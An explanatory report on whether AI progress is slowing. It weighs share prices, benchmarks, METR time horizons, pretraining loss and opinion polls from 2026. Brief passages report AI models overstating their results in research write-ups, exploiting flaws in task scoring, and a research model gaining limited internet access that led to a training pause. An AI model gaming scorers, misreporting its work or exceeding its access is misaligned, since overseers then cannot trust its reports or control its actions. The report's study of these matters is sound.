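# Is AI progress slowing? Public and expert views, and what stock prices and other market signals can tell us

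## What a slowdown in AI would be, and what a share price measures

In November 2026 fund managers cut their allocations to technology shares by the most in any month since June 2006 (John, *Investors slashed tech exposure allocations by most since 2006*, 2026). On 20 November the Nasdaq Composite, a US share index weighted heavily towards technology companies, fell 5.28% (Xinhua, *U.S. stocks plunge as AI rout deepens*, 2026). The same day Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous open problem in mathematics. Alpöge found the proof with Anthropic's AI model Claude, and independent mathematicians confirmed it by computer the next day (Williams, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, 2026).

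Within a week the Nasdaq had regained everything it lost on 20 November, going by the closing figures in KSL's *Stocks jump to close out an erratic week* (2026). But the contrast raises the question of whether investors' loss of confidence in AI companies is evidence that AI itself is advancing more slowly. People who want to know the pace of AI progress can look at tests of AI systems, opinion polls, surveys of experts, forecasts and market signals. Market signals are prices, yields or surveys of investors used to infer what investors expect. These kinds of evidence often disagree, partly because they measure different things under the same name.

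### Four meanings of "AI is slowing"

In the most literal sense, a slowdown in AI means that capability rises by less than it used to. Capability is what an AI system can do, as shown by tests or completed work, regardless of what it earns. Suppose each new frontier model (one of the most capable models at a given date) improves on the last by a smaller margin. A law firm still working out how to use last year's model would hardly notice, and it could go on extending AI to more of its staff, and paying more for it, for years. EconoFact's *Tracking the AI Boom* (2025) treats a plateau in the technology as a possibility on which informed people disagree.

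"AI is slowing" can also mean that adoption by businesses and the public is spreading less quickly. Distrust could cause this without any change in the technology. Brookings' *Is there an AI bubble?* (2025) points out that trust and adoption have historically gone together, and that many people worry about safety, privacy and jobs. For example, hospitals that refuse to let any AI system access patient records would refuse a much better model too. The developer's revenue may still grow if its existing customers buy more.

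Revenue can stall while everything else speeds up. If competition halves the price of a given amount of AI work and customers respond by buying twice as much, use doubles but revenue stays the same. Investment can stall for reasons unrelated to the technology. When technology shares slumped on 5 November 2026, Reuters' *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day* (2026) traced the fall to worries that the Democrats' victory in the US midterm elections would slow the building of data centres, the warehouses of computers that train and run AI models. Analysts at the bank UBS estimated that pauses in construction could put about 30% of the US capacity due in 2028 at risk, but such pauses would not make existing models less capable.

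Finally, developers may hold back on purpose. A company might finish a more capable model but withhold it for six months of safety tests, while customers keep paying for the current one. Capability would appear to slow to outsiders, who can test only the models the company lets them use. If the company also stops training new models, capability really does slow, but the company can reverse that decision, whereas it could not simply reverse a technical limit.

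These four can happen separately, though over several years they affect one another. If revenue disappoints, companies have less to spend on computers, and if better models need more computers, capability will later improve more slowly. Falling investment is therefore a possible early warning of a later slowdown in capability, but how good a warning depends on how much progress depends on spending. The Brookings commentary lists six indicators for judging whether AI is in a bubble: investment, construction times, adoption, prices, competition and public trust. None of them tests what AI can do, which is reasonable for judging a bubble, but it means that all six could worsen in a year of rapid technical advance.

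### Levels, rates and changes in rates

A second confusion is about arithmetic. Here are three ways the best score on an imaginary test of AI systems, with no maximum score, might change over five years.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Year 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doubling | 10 | 20 | 40 | 80 | 160 |
| Steady | 10 | 20 | 30 | 40 | 50 |
| Slowing | 10 | 20 | 28 | 34 | 38 |

The score in any one year is a level, and the amount it rises from one year to the next is a rate. The pace of progress is that rate, and a slowdown is a fall in it. In the bottom row the yearly gains are 10, 8, 6 and 4, so progress is slowing, even though each year's best system beats all earlier ones. The fact that the newest model is the best yet therefore does not rule out a slowdown, and showing that progress has slowed does not show that it has stopped or that AI has got worse.

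In the middle row, progress is steady at 10 points a year, but growth as a percentage of the previous score falls from 100% to 50%, then 33%, then 25%. Both descriptions are correct, and people arguing about whether AI is slowing may disagree only because they have different ones in mind. Progress can also seem slow compared with what people expected. Anyone who saw the first two scores and assumed they would keep doubling would have predicted 160 in year five, when the actual score was 50. That person has good reason to be disappointed, although the yearly gain never shrank.

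Share prices often reflect this kind of disappointment. Suppose a hyperscaler (one of the few very large companies that build and rent out data centres) has capital spending, on lasting assets such as buildings and chips, of $100 billion one year, then $150 billion, $200 billion and $200 billion again. Its spending is still at its peak in the fourth year, but growth in that spending has fallen from 50% to 33% to zero. An investor who bought shares in its chip supplier at a price that assumed years of further growth has paid too much.

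### What a share price measures

A share is a part of a company's ownership. Someone who holds one of a company's million shares owns a millionth of it and has a claim on a millionth of whatever profits it pays out, now or later. The share's price is what the latest buyer and seller agreed on. The basic reason to buy a share is the profit the company is expected to make in the years ahead, so the price is in that sense an estimate of future profits.

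A share price is an estimate of the company's future profits in today's money. A dollar next year is worth less than a dollar now, because today's dollar could be invested in the meantime and next year's may never come. The discount rate is the yearly rate at which investors mark down future money to get its value today. At a rate of 10%, $110 a year from now is worth $100 today, and $100 ten years from now is worth about $39. At 5%, that $100 in ten years is worth about $61. A change in the discount rate can therefore move a share price a long way even if investors expect the same profits from the company. Shares in companies whose profits lie mostly in the distant future are the most sensitive. In mid-November 2026 an investor could earn about 5% a year by lending to the US government for ten years, going by the figures in Xinhua's *U.S. stocks close lower as Nvidia CEO exit rattles AI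 trade* (2026), and would want more than that from a risky share.

Prices also reflect what investors expect to happen. Investors say that an event is "priced in" when they already expect it, so that its arrival does not move the price. For example, Xinhua reported that on 12 November traders saw a 91% chance that the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, would raise its interest rate by a quarter of a percentage point in December. A share that would be worth $90 after a rate rise and $100 without one should then trade at about $90.90, leaving aside any extra reward for risk. It would lose only 90 cents if the Federal Reserve raised the rate, but gain $9.10 if it did nothing. Prices move when events differ from what investors expected, so even an enormous event may not visibly move them if everyone saw it coming.

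Real price movements are harder to interpret. On 17 November Nvidia, the largest supplier of AI chips, announced quarterly revenue of $115.8 billion, up 103% from a year earlier and above the roughly $109 billion that Wall Street expected, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks end mixed as Nvidia's post-earnings rally fizzles* (2026). The shares rose at first, then gave up the gain and ended the next day down 2.89%, according to EconoTimes' *Nasdaq 100 Advances 0.42% as Dow and S&P 500 Both Decline* (2026). Investors may have privately hoped for more than the published forecasts, in which case the share price already reflected even faster growth. But Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had resigned only days before (the company later reinstated him), and new signs of a rise in interest rates came out on the 18th. Interest rates alone cannot explain the fall, because the rival chipmaker Advanced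 Micro Devices (AMD) faced the same rates and rose 5.31% that day. Beyond that, the cause cannot be determined from the price movement.

The efficient market hypothesis is the general claim that prices already reflect, or "price in", available information. The argument for it is that anyone who spots a share that is underpriced, given what is publicly known, can profit by buying it, and this buying raises the price until the share is no longer underpriced. If so, nobody can reliably beat the market with information that everyone has. The hypothesis does not require investors to foresee the future, so a price can be the best guess at the time and still turn out badly wrong.

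Economists distinguish three versions of the claim that prices reflect available information. The weak version covers only past prices, the middle version covers all public information, and the strong version covers private information too. The distinction matters for AI because a developer's staff may know what an unreleased model can do months before anyone else. Under the middle version, that knowledge doesn't affect prices until the company publishes it or somebody leaks it.

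Critics of the hypothesis reply that a wrong price can last, because a trader who bets against an overpriced share may run out of money before the price falls. The hypothesis is also hard to test, because nobody can observe the "right" price. Researchers have to compare the actual price with a model's estimate of the right one, and when the two differ, either the market or the model may be wrong.

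A bubble is a period in which prices are well above what the assets' future earnings can justify. According to EconoFact, a bubble usually forms when investors buy because they hope to sell at a higher price. Their buying pushes the price up, which attracts more money, until investors lose confidence and prices collapse. EconoFact distinguishes this from overbuilding in the real economy, where companies race to build far more capacity than anyone yet needs, though it says the two usually occur together. Both can happen even if the technology works. EconoFact also describes a "profitability bust", in which AI delivers real economic gains and the companies that use it prosper, but its makers cannot capture enough of those gains to recover their investment.

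The two ideas lead to different interpretations of a sharp fall in AI shares. Someone who accepts the efficient market hypothesis will take it as a sign that investors have learned something, perhaps about AI. But if the shares were in a bubble, as others think, investors are giving up on prices that never made sense, and the fall is little evidence about the technology. Settling the matter would take a sound estimate of future earnings, but the two sides disagree about what those earnings will be. Brookings concedes that experts can rarely identify a bubble before it bursts.

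### Which companies count as "AI stocks"

The term "AI stocks" covers companies with quite different businesses, and a development that helps one group can hurt another. Financial journalists often write about these stocks as if they were all alike.

| Group | Examples | What it sells | How its shares could fall while AI advances |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chipmakers | Nvidia, AMD, Broadcom | Processors and other parts for data centres | Customers cut capital spending, or new models need fewer chips |
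| Hyperscalers | Amazon, Microsoft, Google | Computing power, along with much else | Data centres cost more than customers will pay to use them |
| Software firms | Intuit | Programs for businesses and households | Customers get AI to do the same work |
| AI developers | Anthropic | Access to AI models | Rivals match the models and force prices down |

These categories overlap. Google builds frontier models, designs chips and rents out data centres. Smaller companies such as CoreWeave and Nebius do little but rent out AI computing power, which leaves them more exposed than a hyperscaler with income from online shopping or advertising. Anthropic raised a record $81.3 billion when it listed its shares in November 2026, as CBS News reported in *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). It is the first major developer of frontier models whose own shares the public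 can trade. Before that, investors with a view about such a company had to trade shares in its suppliers, partners or competitors instead.

The groups' share prices can move in different directions partly because one company's revenue is another's cost. When a hyperscaler buys fewer chips, it keeps cash that would otherwise have gone to Nvidia. EconoFact noted at the end of 2025 that chipmakers' profits had soared while income from AI software remained quite limited. Companies within a group also compete. On 12 November 2026, the day Huang's resignation became public, Xinhua reported that Nvidia fell 4.34% while AMD rose 5.86% and Broadcom 5.54%. Jed Ellerbroek, a portfolio manager at Argent Capital Management, told the agency that "the demand for the chips is not going down" and that buyers would switch to another company's chips if Nvidia's stopped being the best.

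On other days nearly everything falls together. On 20 November Nvidia lost 14.01%, CoreWeave 12.02%, Anthropic 8.5% and Intuit 12.77%. Even then, Xinhua reported problems specific to some of these companies. Nvidia's fall followed reports that the US financial regulator was examining its accounts, and Intuit had just lowered its forecast for the months ahead, although its results beat expectations.

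## Direct measurements of the pace of AI progress

Share prices are at best an indirect guide to how fast AI is improving, because they also respond to interest rates, accounting inquiries and much else. Researchers can measure progress more directly by testing AI systems and comparing the results with earlier ones. In 2026, most of these tests showed capability rising at least as fast as before, though estimates of any speedup varied. The best models still failed at some ordinary work.

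### Benchmark scores

Researchers compare AI models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks usually scored by the percentage a model gets right. These scores can rise quickly, as they did on FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems from the research group Epoch AI. When Epoch launched the benchmark's hardest level, Tier 4, in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of the problems. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised version, as QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). Epoch then declared the tier saturated, meaning that scores were too close to the maximum to show further progress.

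Scores level off as models approach a benchmark's maximum, which can look like a slowdown in AI progress. The next model can gain at most 2.4 points on Tier 4, so its scores will flatten in 2027 even if progress doubles in speed.

Scores near the top also mislead in a less obvious way. A rise from 90% to 97% looks small beside a rise from 50% to 70%. But the model's errors have fallen from 10% to 3%. Someone who checks its work on 1,000 tasks now has 30 mistakes to fix instead of 100, a cut of 70%. The rise from 50% to 70% cuts errors by only 40%. (Very close to 100%, some of the remaining "errors" may be mistakes in the test's own answers.)

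Unsolved problems avoid saturation because nobody has written down the answers. The most famous example is the November proof of the Riemann hypothesis. It shows that AI has reached a new level in mathematics, but a single proof is a poor measure of pace. To calculate a rate from such results, researchers would need to know how many comparable problems AI systems attempted each year and how many they failed to solve.

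### An index of many benchmarks

Epoch AI's answer to saturation is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which puts scores from many benchmarks on one scale. Epoch AI's *Methodology* borrows the technique from educational testing, where examiners need to compare students who sat different papers. The trick is to estimate the ability of every student and the difficulty of every paper together. For AI models the basic equation is:

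expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

Here C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and a is how steeply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. A computer looks for the values that best fit all the known scores. Easy benchmarks distinguish among weak models, hard ones distinguish among strong models, and models tested on both kinds make it possible to put all the models on one scale. Epoch AI explains that this allows comparisons over periods long enough for individual benchmarks to saturate.

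Under the equation, that rise from 90% to 97% takes the same gain in capability as a rise from 50% to 78%, whatever the value of a.

A single ECI value means little, and the size of a point depends on the equation, so people mostly use the index to compare rates of improvement. Aigazine reported that the best models had gained about 8.1 points a year until April 2024 and about 15.3 a year afterwards. To test for such a change, analysts check whether two lines that meet at a bend fit the scores better than one straight line, by more than chance would explain. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind ECI, presents detecting sudden accelerations as one use of the index.

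A second acceleration appeared at Anthropic in late 2025. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, spent several months examining the company's internal data. It concluded that capability was rising about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times, according to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026). ("RSI" is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.) METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI's work on AI research.

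Outsiders cannot fully check this conclusion. METR discloses in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, and that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations.

The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist offers a different explanation in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*. OpenAI's slope roughly doubled in 2024, when the company introduced models that reason at length before answering. Developers produce these models with reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for successful attempts. Anthropic's slope did not change then but roughly doubled in late 2025, so Anthropic may have got the same benefit later. If so, the frontier did not accelerate twice, and there is less reason to think AI is speeding up its own development. A one-time change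 of method would bend the trend line once, whereas AI that speeds up AI research should keep bending it upwards, but the data do not yet show which is happening.

### The length of task a model can finish

METR's best-known measure is the time horizon. According to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR pays skilled professionals to attempt tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. It then runs each AI model six times on every task. Models mostly succeed on short tasks and fail on long ones, so METR fits an S-shaped curve that predicts a model's chance of success from how long the task takes people. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which that chance is 50%.

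The two hours in a two-hour horizon are the time a person would need for the task, and the model usually finishes several times faster. METR's tasks suit someone new to the project and have clear, automatically checkable goals, so a two-hour horizon doesn't mean that AI can do whatever a given employee does in two hours.

The first five rows below come from Import AI's *Automating AI Research* (2026). The last row is based on a newer set of tasks and comes from Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026), which cites the news site The Information.

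| Date | Model | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | GPT-3.5 | About 30 seconds |
| 2023 | GPT-4 | 4 minutes |
| 2024 | o1 | 40 minutes |
| 2025 | GPT-5.2 | About 6 hours |
| Early 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | About 12 hours |
| November 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | About a working week |

Because the horizon grows exponentially, METR expresses its pace as a doubling time. A one-hour horizon that doubles every seven months reaches 16 hours after 28 months. If it doubles every four months, it reaches 128 hours in the same time. Progress accelerates when the doubling time gets shorter.

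Now suppose that the horizon doubles every four months for a year, reaching eight hours, but then takes seven months to double again. Progress has slowed, even though the horizon grew by about 1.1 hours per month over those seven months, up from 1 hour per month over the previous four. The slowdown would be hard to see on a chart in plain hours, because the line would keep getting steeper, but it would show up as a bend on a chart that gives each doubling the same height.

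In METR's measurements so far, by contrast, progress has sped up. METR (2026) put the time horizon's doubling time at around seven months for 2019 to 2025. A later fit to models released since 2023 gave about 129 days, with a range of 104 to 158, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated the measurements in November 2026, and Faisal gives the resulting doubling time as roughly 3.6 months. At that pace the horizon grows about tenfold in a year, compared with a little over threefold at seven months.

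*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reworked the analysis to allow for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. The horizons themselves were much less certain, and a systematic error in the human times could shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. It is therefore safer to claim that the horizon doubles about every four months than that a particular model has a horizon of 12 hours.

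METR's estimates are weakest for long tasks. In January 2026 it had measured human times for only five of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and estimated the rest. In March, correcting a statistical mistake lowered recent models' time horizons by up to 20%, and METR noted that the results were becoming more sensitive to statistical choices as fewer tasks remained that models could not do. By May it was warning that values above 16 hours were unreliable. The November update added much longer tasks, which should help, though long tasks are the hardest to time.

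Another problem is that the same proportional rise in time horizon may not always reflect the same improvement in ability. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that two-minute tasks were nearly as hard for AI as 30-minute tasks. Beyond 30 minutes, difficulty rose steadily with length. Raising the horizon from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold rises. Frontier models made most of that easier rise between GPT-4 and o1, so the horizon probably overstates how much they improved in that period. This makes the later gains more impressive, since they came where longer tasks were substantially harder.

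### How well models predict text

In November 2026 OpenAI published a measure that companies usually keep private, called pretraining loss. During pretraining, a model learns to predict text, before it learns to follow instructions or solve problems. The loss measures how badly the model predicts text it has not seen, so lower is better. Researchers also express it as perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely options the model is choosing among for the next piece of text. Loss is the logarithm of perplexity. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wants loss to become a shared measure because it has no pass mark and saturates slowly.

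*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) fits a bent line to the losses of 13 models since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same sample of OpenAI's own code. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterward, roughly seven times faster. If the losses are in natural logarithms, perplexity fell by 2% a year before the change and 14% a year after it.

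Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that METR found no bend in the ECI or in its own index to match the one in OpenAI's loss, so capability may not have accelerated as sharply as loss. The speed-up in loss also ranges from four to ten times depending on how one draws the line. In *gw's Shortform*, LessWrong contributor gw (2026) suggests that OpenAI had failed for two years to scale up pretraining and then caught up all at once, which would make the earlier slope unusually flat and exaggerate the contrast. Anthropic's figures fit that suggestion, because its loss kept falling before 2026 and shows a less distinct bend, although the two companies used different test data.

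Loss also leaves out everything a model learns after pretraining, as Anthropic's chief science officer points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), a reply to Pachocki. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had about the same loss, but *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives their capability scores as 127 and 149. At the frontier's pace of 15.3 points a year, that 22-point gain equals about 17 months of progress. Much of it came from reinforcement learning. Someone who tracked only OpenAI's loss in 2024 and 2025 might well have agreed with those who said at the time that AI had hit a wall.

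### Cost, and AI's part in AI research

Researchers can also measure the cost of reaching a fixed result. If one model scores 80% on a test for $1,000 and a model a year later scores 80% for $100, the cost has fallen by 90%. This measure keeps working after a benchmark saturates. However, developers can cut prices for commercial reasons, a problem researchers can avoid by measuring computing power instead of dollars.

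TasteVal, a test from Jaffe and Sherburn (2026), measures how well AI models choose experiments in AI research. In eight open-ended tasks, the model designs experiments and draws conclusions, while a separate coding agent, the same for every model, runs them. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient with experimental computing power as the best of 24 recruited experts on each task. Efficiency on the test has doubled about every three months since December 2025. These figures leave out the cost of running Claude itself, so they don't reflect the total cost of the research.

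AI companies also publish estimates of how much of their own research AI now does. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October the company's agents completed, without help, 46% of the tasks they were given that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Anthropic estimated in September that Claude had led 26% of the company's research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. Claude also wrote over 90% of Anthropic's code contributions in September, according to Infobae's *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (2026).

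The last of these figures is the most striking and probably the least informative. If writing code takes up half of a research team's time and AI cuts that to nothing, the team finishes projects at most twice as fast, because it still has the other half of its work to do. Anthropic's estimate of research led by Claude is more relevant, but it relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models. OpenAI's success rate depends on which tasks its staff choose to give the agents. The rate could rise without any improvement in the models as staff learn what the agents are good at, or fall as they try harder tasks.

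A better question is whether research as a whole is moving faster. Under Anthropic's formal threshold, AI has dramatically accelerated progress once capabilities improve twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, provided that AI's work is a plausible cause. The company told prospective shareholders that it might soon meet this threshold. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) argues from METR's assessment that Anthropic already has. Cotra works at METR but did not see the unredacted report. METR's estimate of the speedup ranges from 1.3 to 3 times, so Anthropic could be well short of the threshold or far past it.

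### Where the best models still fail

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (2026) describes an October 2026 test by Epoch AI of whether AI models could invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they had not seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both models overstated their results in their write-ups. Two newer models did better but still fell short, and they already knew of the method, so their results are weaker evidence of an ability to invent.

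This result is compatible with TasteVal's because TasteVal rewards a sensible choice of the next experiment, whereas Epoch's test required an idea that worked. Kirgis and colleagues (2026) found a similar gap in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, where agents did all the engineering for two unpublished research questions, but the scientists who had originally answered those questions rejected both results. A post on that study, *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, criticizes most benchmarks of AI research for covering only narrow tasks whose results are easy to check.

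METR tried to correct for this in its November update by including tasks that call for judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff considered none of the evaluations designed by AI models useful, and that models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Reinforcement learning works best where a computer can check the answer, as in coding and mathematics, so one would expect skills that require judgment to lag. Epoch AI got a similar result when it tested models on its own office work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of the six models tested, including the two at the top of the ECI, met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

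The sharpest criticism of the time horizon is Naam's (2026) *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, which compares forecasts based on METR's chart with figures on how AI performs on actual work inside OpenAI and Google. For 1 September 2026, a projection from ECI scores gave frontier models a horizon of 26.7 hours at 80% reliability, 133 times OpenAI's own central estimate of about 12 minutes. Naam also finds that OpenAI's horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the projections implied.

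Naam discusses the objection that some real requests may be impossible. If 21% of them are, no model, however capable, can reach 80% success at any task length, and the 80% horizon collapses. The 50% horizon is less sensitive to this. OpenAI's 46% success rate on tasks of two to four hours suggests a 50% horizon of no more than a few hours on its internal work, compared with about a working week on METR's tests. The gap is therefore real, but much smaller than 133 times. The slow growth is more important to Naam's case because it concerns pace. But the evidence for it covers four months at one company, and the success rate on two-to-four-hour tasks doubled between March and October.

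Models also perform unevenly on easy questions. Kelly and colleagues (2026) built *Humanity's First Exam* from 544 questions that people find easy and that at least one model had got wrong. The five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. But those five averaged 86% when they had to answer a question correctly every time, across repeated tries and slightly altered versions. Problems with seeing images accounted for 73% of wrong answers.

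Models also differ in how often they admit they don't know an answer. The testing firm Artificial Analysis asks models factual questions and measures how often they guess instead. In *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), it reported that GPT-6.2 Astra guessed on 59% of the questions it could not answer correctly. In *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026), the same measure was 50% for Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon. The spread suggests that guessing depends heavily on how a developer trains its models, not just on how capable they are.

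Most of these results describe what AI can do at one date, so they don't show that it is improving more slowly. AI that has poor judgment in 2026 may have had far worse judgment in 2025. Uneven abilities would be evidence of a slowdown if the weak ones stopped improving or held back the work of building better models.

### Tuning to the test, and models that outsiders cannot test

Public benchmark scores can overstate the pace of progress. Developers may train their models on tasks resembling a popular benchmark, which makes scores on it rise faster than general ability. Models can also cheat. Metavert reports that reviewers rejected at least 16% of the apparent successes on METR's tasks longer than eight hours, for example because the model had exploited a flaw in the scoring. If cheating becomes more common as models improve, it will make progress look faster as well as raise scores.

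Leaving out unreleased models causes the opposite error. METR publishes time horizons only for public models, and by August 2026 it had no figure for Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 or GPT-5.5. Mowshowitz notes that the public models alone could suggest that Anthropic made one sudden jump with its Mythos model and otherwise kept to its old pace. Including internal models makes that interpretation hard to defend and raises the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 to about 1.9 times.

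The problem could soon get worse. Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (2026) that Anthropic and OpenAI both have internal models far more powerful than their public ones, and that staff are debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only.

Pauses in training, by contrast, slow the growth of capability itself. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October 2026, after a research model gained limited access to the internet, according to the company's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). In August it had announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning, according to Axios's *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules* (2026). If the time horizon doubles every 3.6 months, a complete halt of 11 days would leave it about 7% lower than it would otherwise have been, a difference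 too small for any of the measures above to detect. A six-month pause would show up clearly, but an outsider who didn't know about it could mistake the slowdown for a technical limit.

### What a real slowdown would look like

A single disappointing model would not show that AI progress is slowing, because companies sometimes make mistakes, as OpenAI may have done with pretraining. Improvement would have to slow on several measures that still have room to improve, such as the ECI, the time horizon on newly added long tasks, and the computing power needed for a fixed result. The slowdown would have to last several generations of models, appear at more than one leading developer, and include models that companies have not released. Researchers would also have to rule out deliberate pauses. If investment had fallen too, the slowdown would still be real, but it would not show that the technology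 was near its limits.

The post *METR Time Horizons* argued after METR's January update that growth had been fast partly because companies were shifting computing power into reinforcement learning, and that it would probably slow in 2026 or 2027, once they had less left to shift. The doubling time of 3.6 months in November does not show a slowdown yet.

A slowdown would take time to confirm. If the time horizon started at 40 hours, after six months it would be about 127 hours if it kept doubling every 3.6 months, and about 72 if the doubling time went back to seven months. Errors in timing the longest tasks could easily produce that gap, which is less than twofold. After a year, the figures would be about 400 and 130 hours, a threefold difference that timing errors would be much less likely to explain.

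## What opinion polls say about the pace of AI

In 2026 polls, most Americans said that AI was moving too fast, and very few said that it was moving too slowly. Those answers mainly show what people want, so they are weak evidence about whether progress is speeding up or slowing down. Pollsters rarely, if ever, ask whether AI is improving faster or slower than it used to, and most people have never seen measures of progress such as METR's time horizons or Epoch AI's index.

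### Whether AI has moved faster than people expected

The nearest substitute is a question in Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). On 19–23 March 2026, interviewers telephoned 1,397 US adults and asked whether AI development was moving faster than they had expected, not as fast, or about as fast. Of those surveyed, 51% said faster, 38% said about as fast, and 8% said not as fast.

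This is the best polling evidence that the public has not noticed a slowdown, but the answers depend on people's expectations as well as on the pace of AI. Someone who thought chatbots were a fad would say that even slow progress was faster than expected. An enthusiast who expected AI to be running companies by now could be disappointed in a year of record gains. If the 51% falls in a later poll, AI may have slowed down, or people may have come to expect more.

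Every year since 2022, the polling company Ipsos has asked people in about 30 countries whether AI products have "profoundly changed my daily life in the past 3–5 years". Stanford HAI's *Public Opinion* (2026), a chapter of its yearly AI Index, shows that 49% agreed in 2022 and 53% in spring 2025, when Ipsos surveyed 23,216 adults. The mix of countries changed in between, which could account for some of that small rise. METR's time horizon, a measure of AI capability, grew about eightyfold between GPT-3.5 in 2022 and o1 in 2024, so the changes people report in their daily lives do not track capability as METR measures it.

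### Whether AI is moving too fast

Pollsters ask this question far more often. The Pew Research Center asked it of 5,119 US adults in February 2026 (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026, *Americans and AI 2026*). YouGov (2026) asked it in early May and asked a similar question in a second poll three weeks later (YouGov, 2026). The AP-NORC Center asked 2,140 adults in late September (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). The last column below leaves out people who were unsure or gave no answer.

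| Poll | Dates in 2026 | Too fast | About right | Too slow | Too fast, among those with an opinion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pew (Gottfried and colleagues) | 17–23 February | 63% | 19% | 2% | 75% |
| YouGov | 9–11 May | 71% | 27% | 2% | 71% |
| YouGov | 29 May–1 June | 65% | 22% | 1% | 74% |
| AP-NORC (Labow) | 24–28 September | 64% | 27% | 8% | 65% |

Whether the share who said "too fast" rose or fell between the two YouGov polls depends on how undecided people are counted. The share seems to have dropped by six points in three weeks, but it rose by three points among people with an opinion. The two polls seem to have asked the question in different forms. The answers to the early May poll add up to 100%, which suggests that it did not offer "not sure" as an option, while about 12% gave no opinion in the later one.

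A bigger problem is that people who say AI is moving "too fast" are comparing its speed with the speed they would like, not with its past speed. Someone could believe that the pace of AI progress has halved since 2024 and still want it to halve again, while someone who believes it is accelerating could be happy with that.

The answers have also barely changed as AI has become more capable. The share of Americans who said "too fast" went from 63% in the February poll to 64% in the September poll. Over the same period, the length of task AI could finish nearly quadrupled, based on the doubling time of 3.6 months that METR's latest measurements imply.

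How people feel about AI, and perhaps about change in general, seems to affect whether they say it is moving too fast. *AI Is Colliding With America's Affordability Crisis* (Blue Rose Research, 2026) reports that 57% of Americans said the world was moving too fast for them to keep up. Many of them would presumably say the same about AI whatever its pace. Views of AI have also become more negative. Quinnipiac University found that the share of Americans who think AI will do more harm than good in their daily lives rose from 44% in April 2025 to 55% in March 2026. Gallup (2026) found that 27% trusted businesses to use AI responsibly, down from 31% a year earlier. People who like a technology less will probably want less of it, and they may express this by telling pollsters that it is moving too fast.

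Some poll questions about the pace of AI concern adoption rather than capability. *To AI or Not To AI?* (Bevan, 2026) describes a Fox News poll in which six in ten voters said the "use" of AI was moving "too quickly".

### Whether opinion shifted in September 2026

Public concern about AI's dangers surged in September. Leaders of companies that build frontier models were calling for a slowdown so that regulation could catch up (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*). A Politico poll that month found that most Americans believed AI could destroy humanity (Landymore, 2026, *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*). One would expect more people to say that AI was moving too fast.

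The AP-NORC poll, taken at the end of that month, shows no such rise. Its 64% is almost the same as Pew's February figure, and among people with an opinion, it is about ten points lower than Pew's. That doesn't prove that opinion held steady or softened, because the polls used different panels and different questions. AP-NORC asked about AI "in the U.S." and recorded almost nobody as undecided. If everyone who was unsure in Pew's poll had been made to choose and had picked "about right", Pew would still have found 63%, and the ten-point gap would almost disappear.

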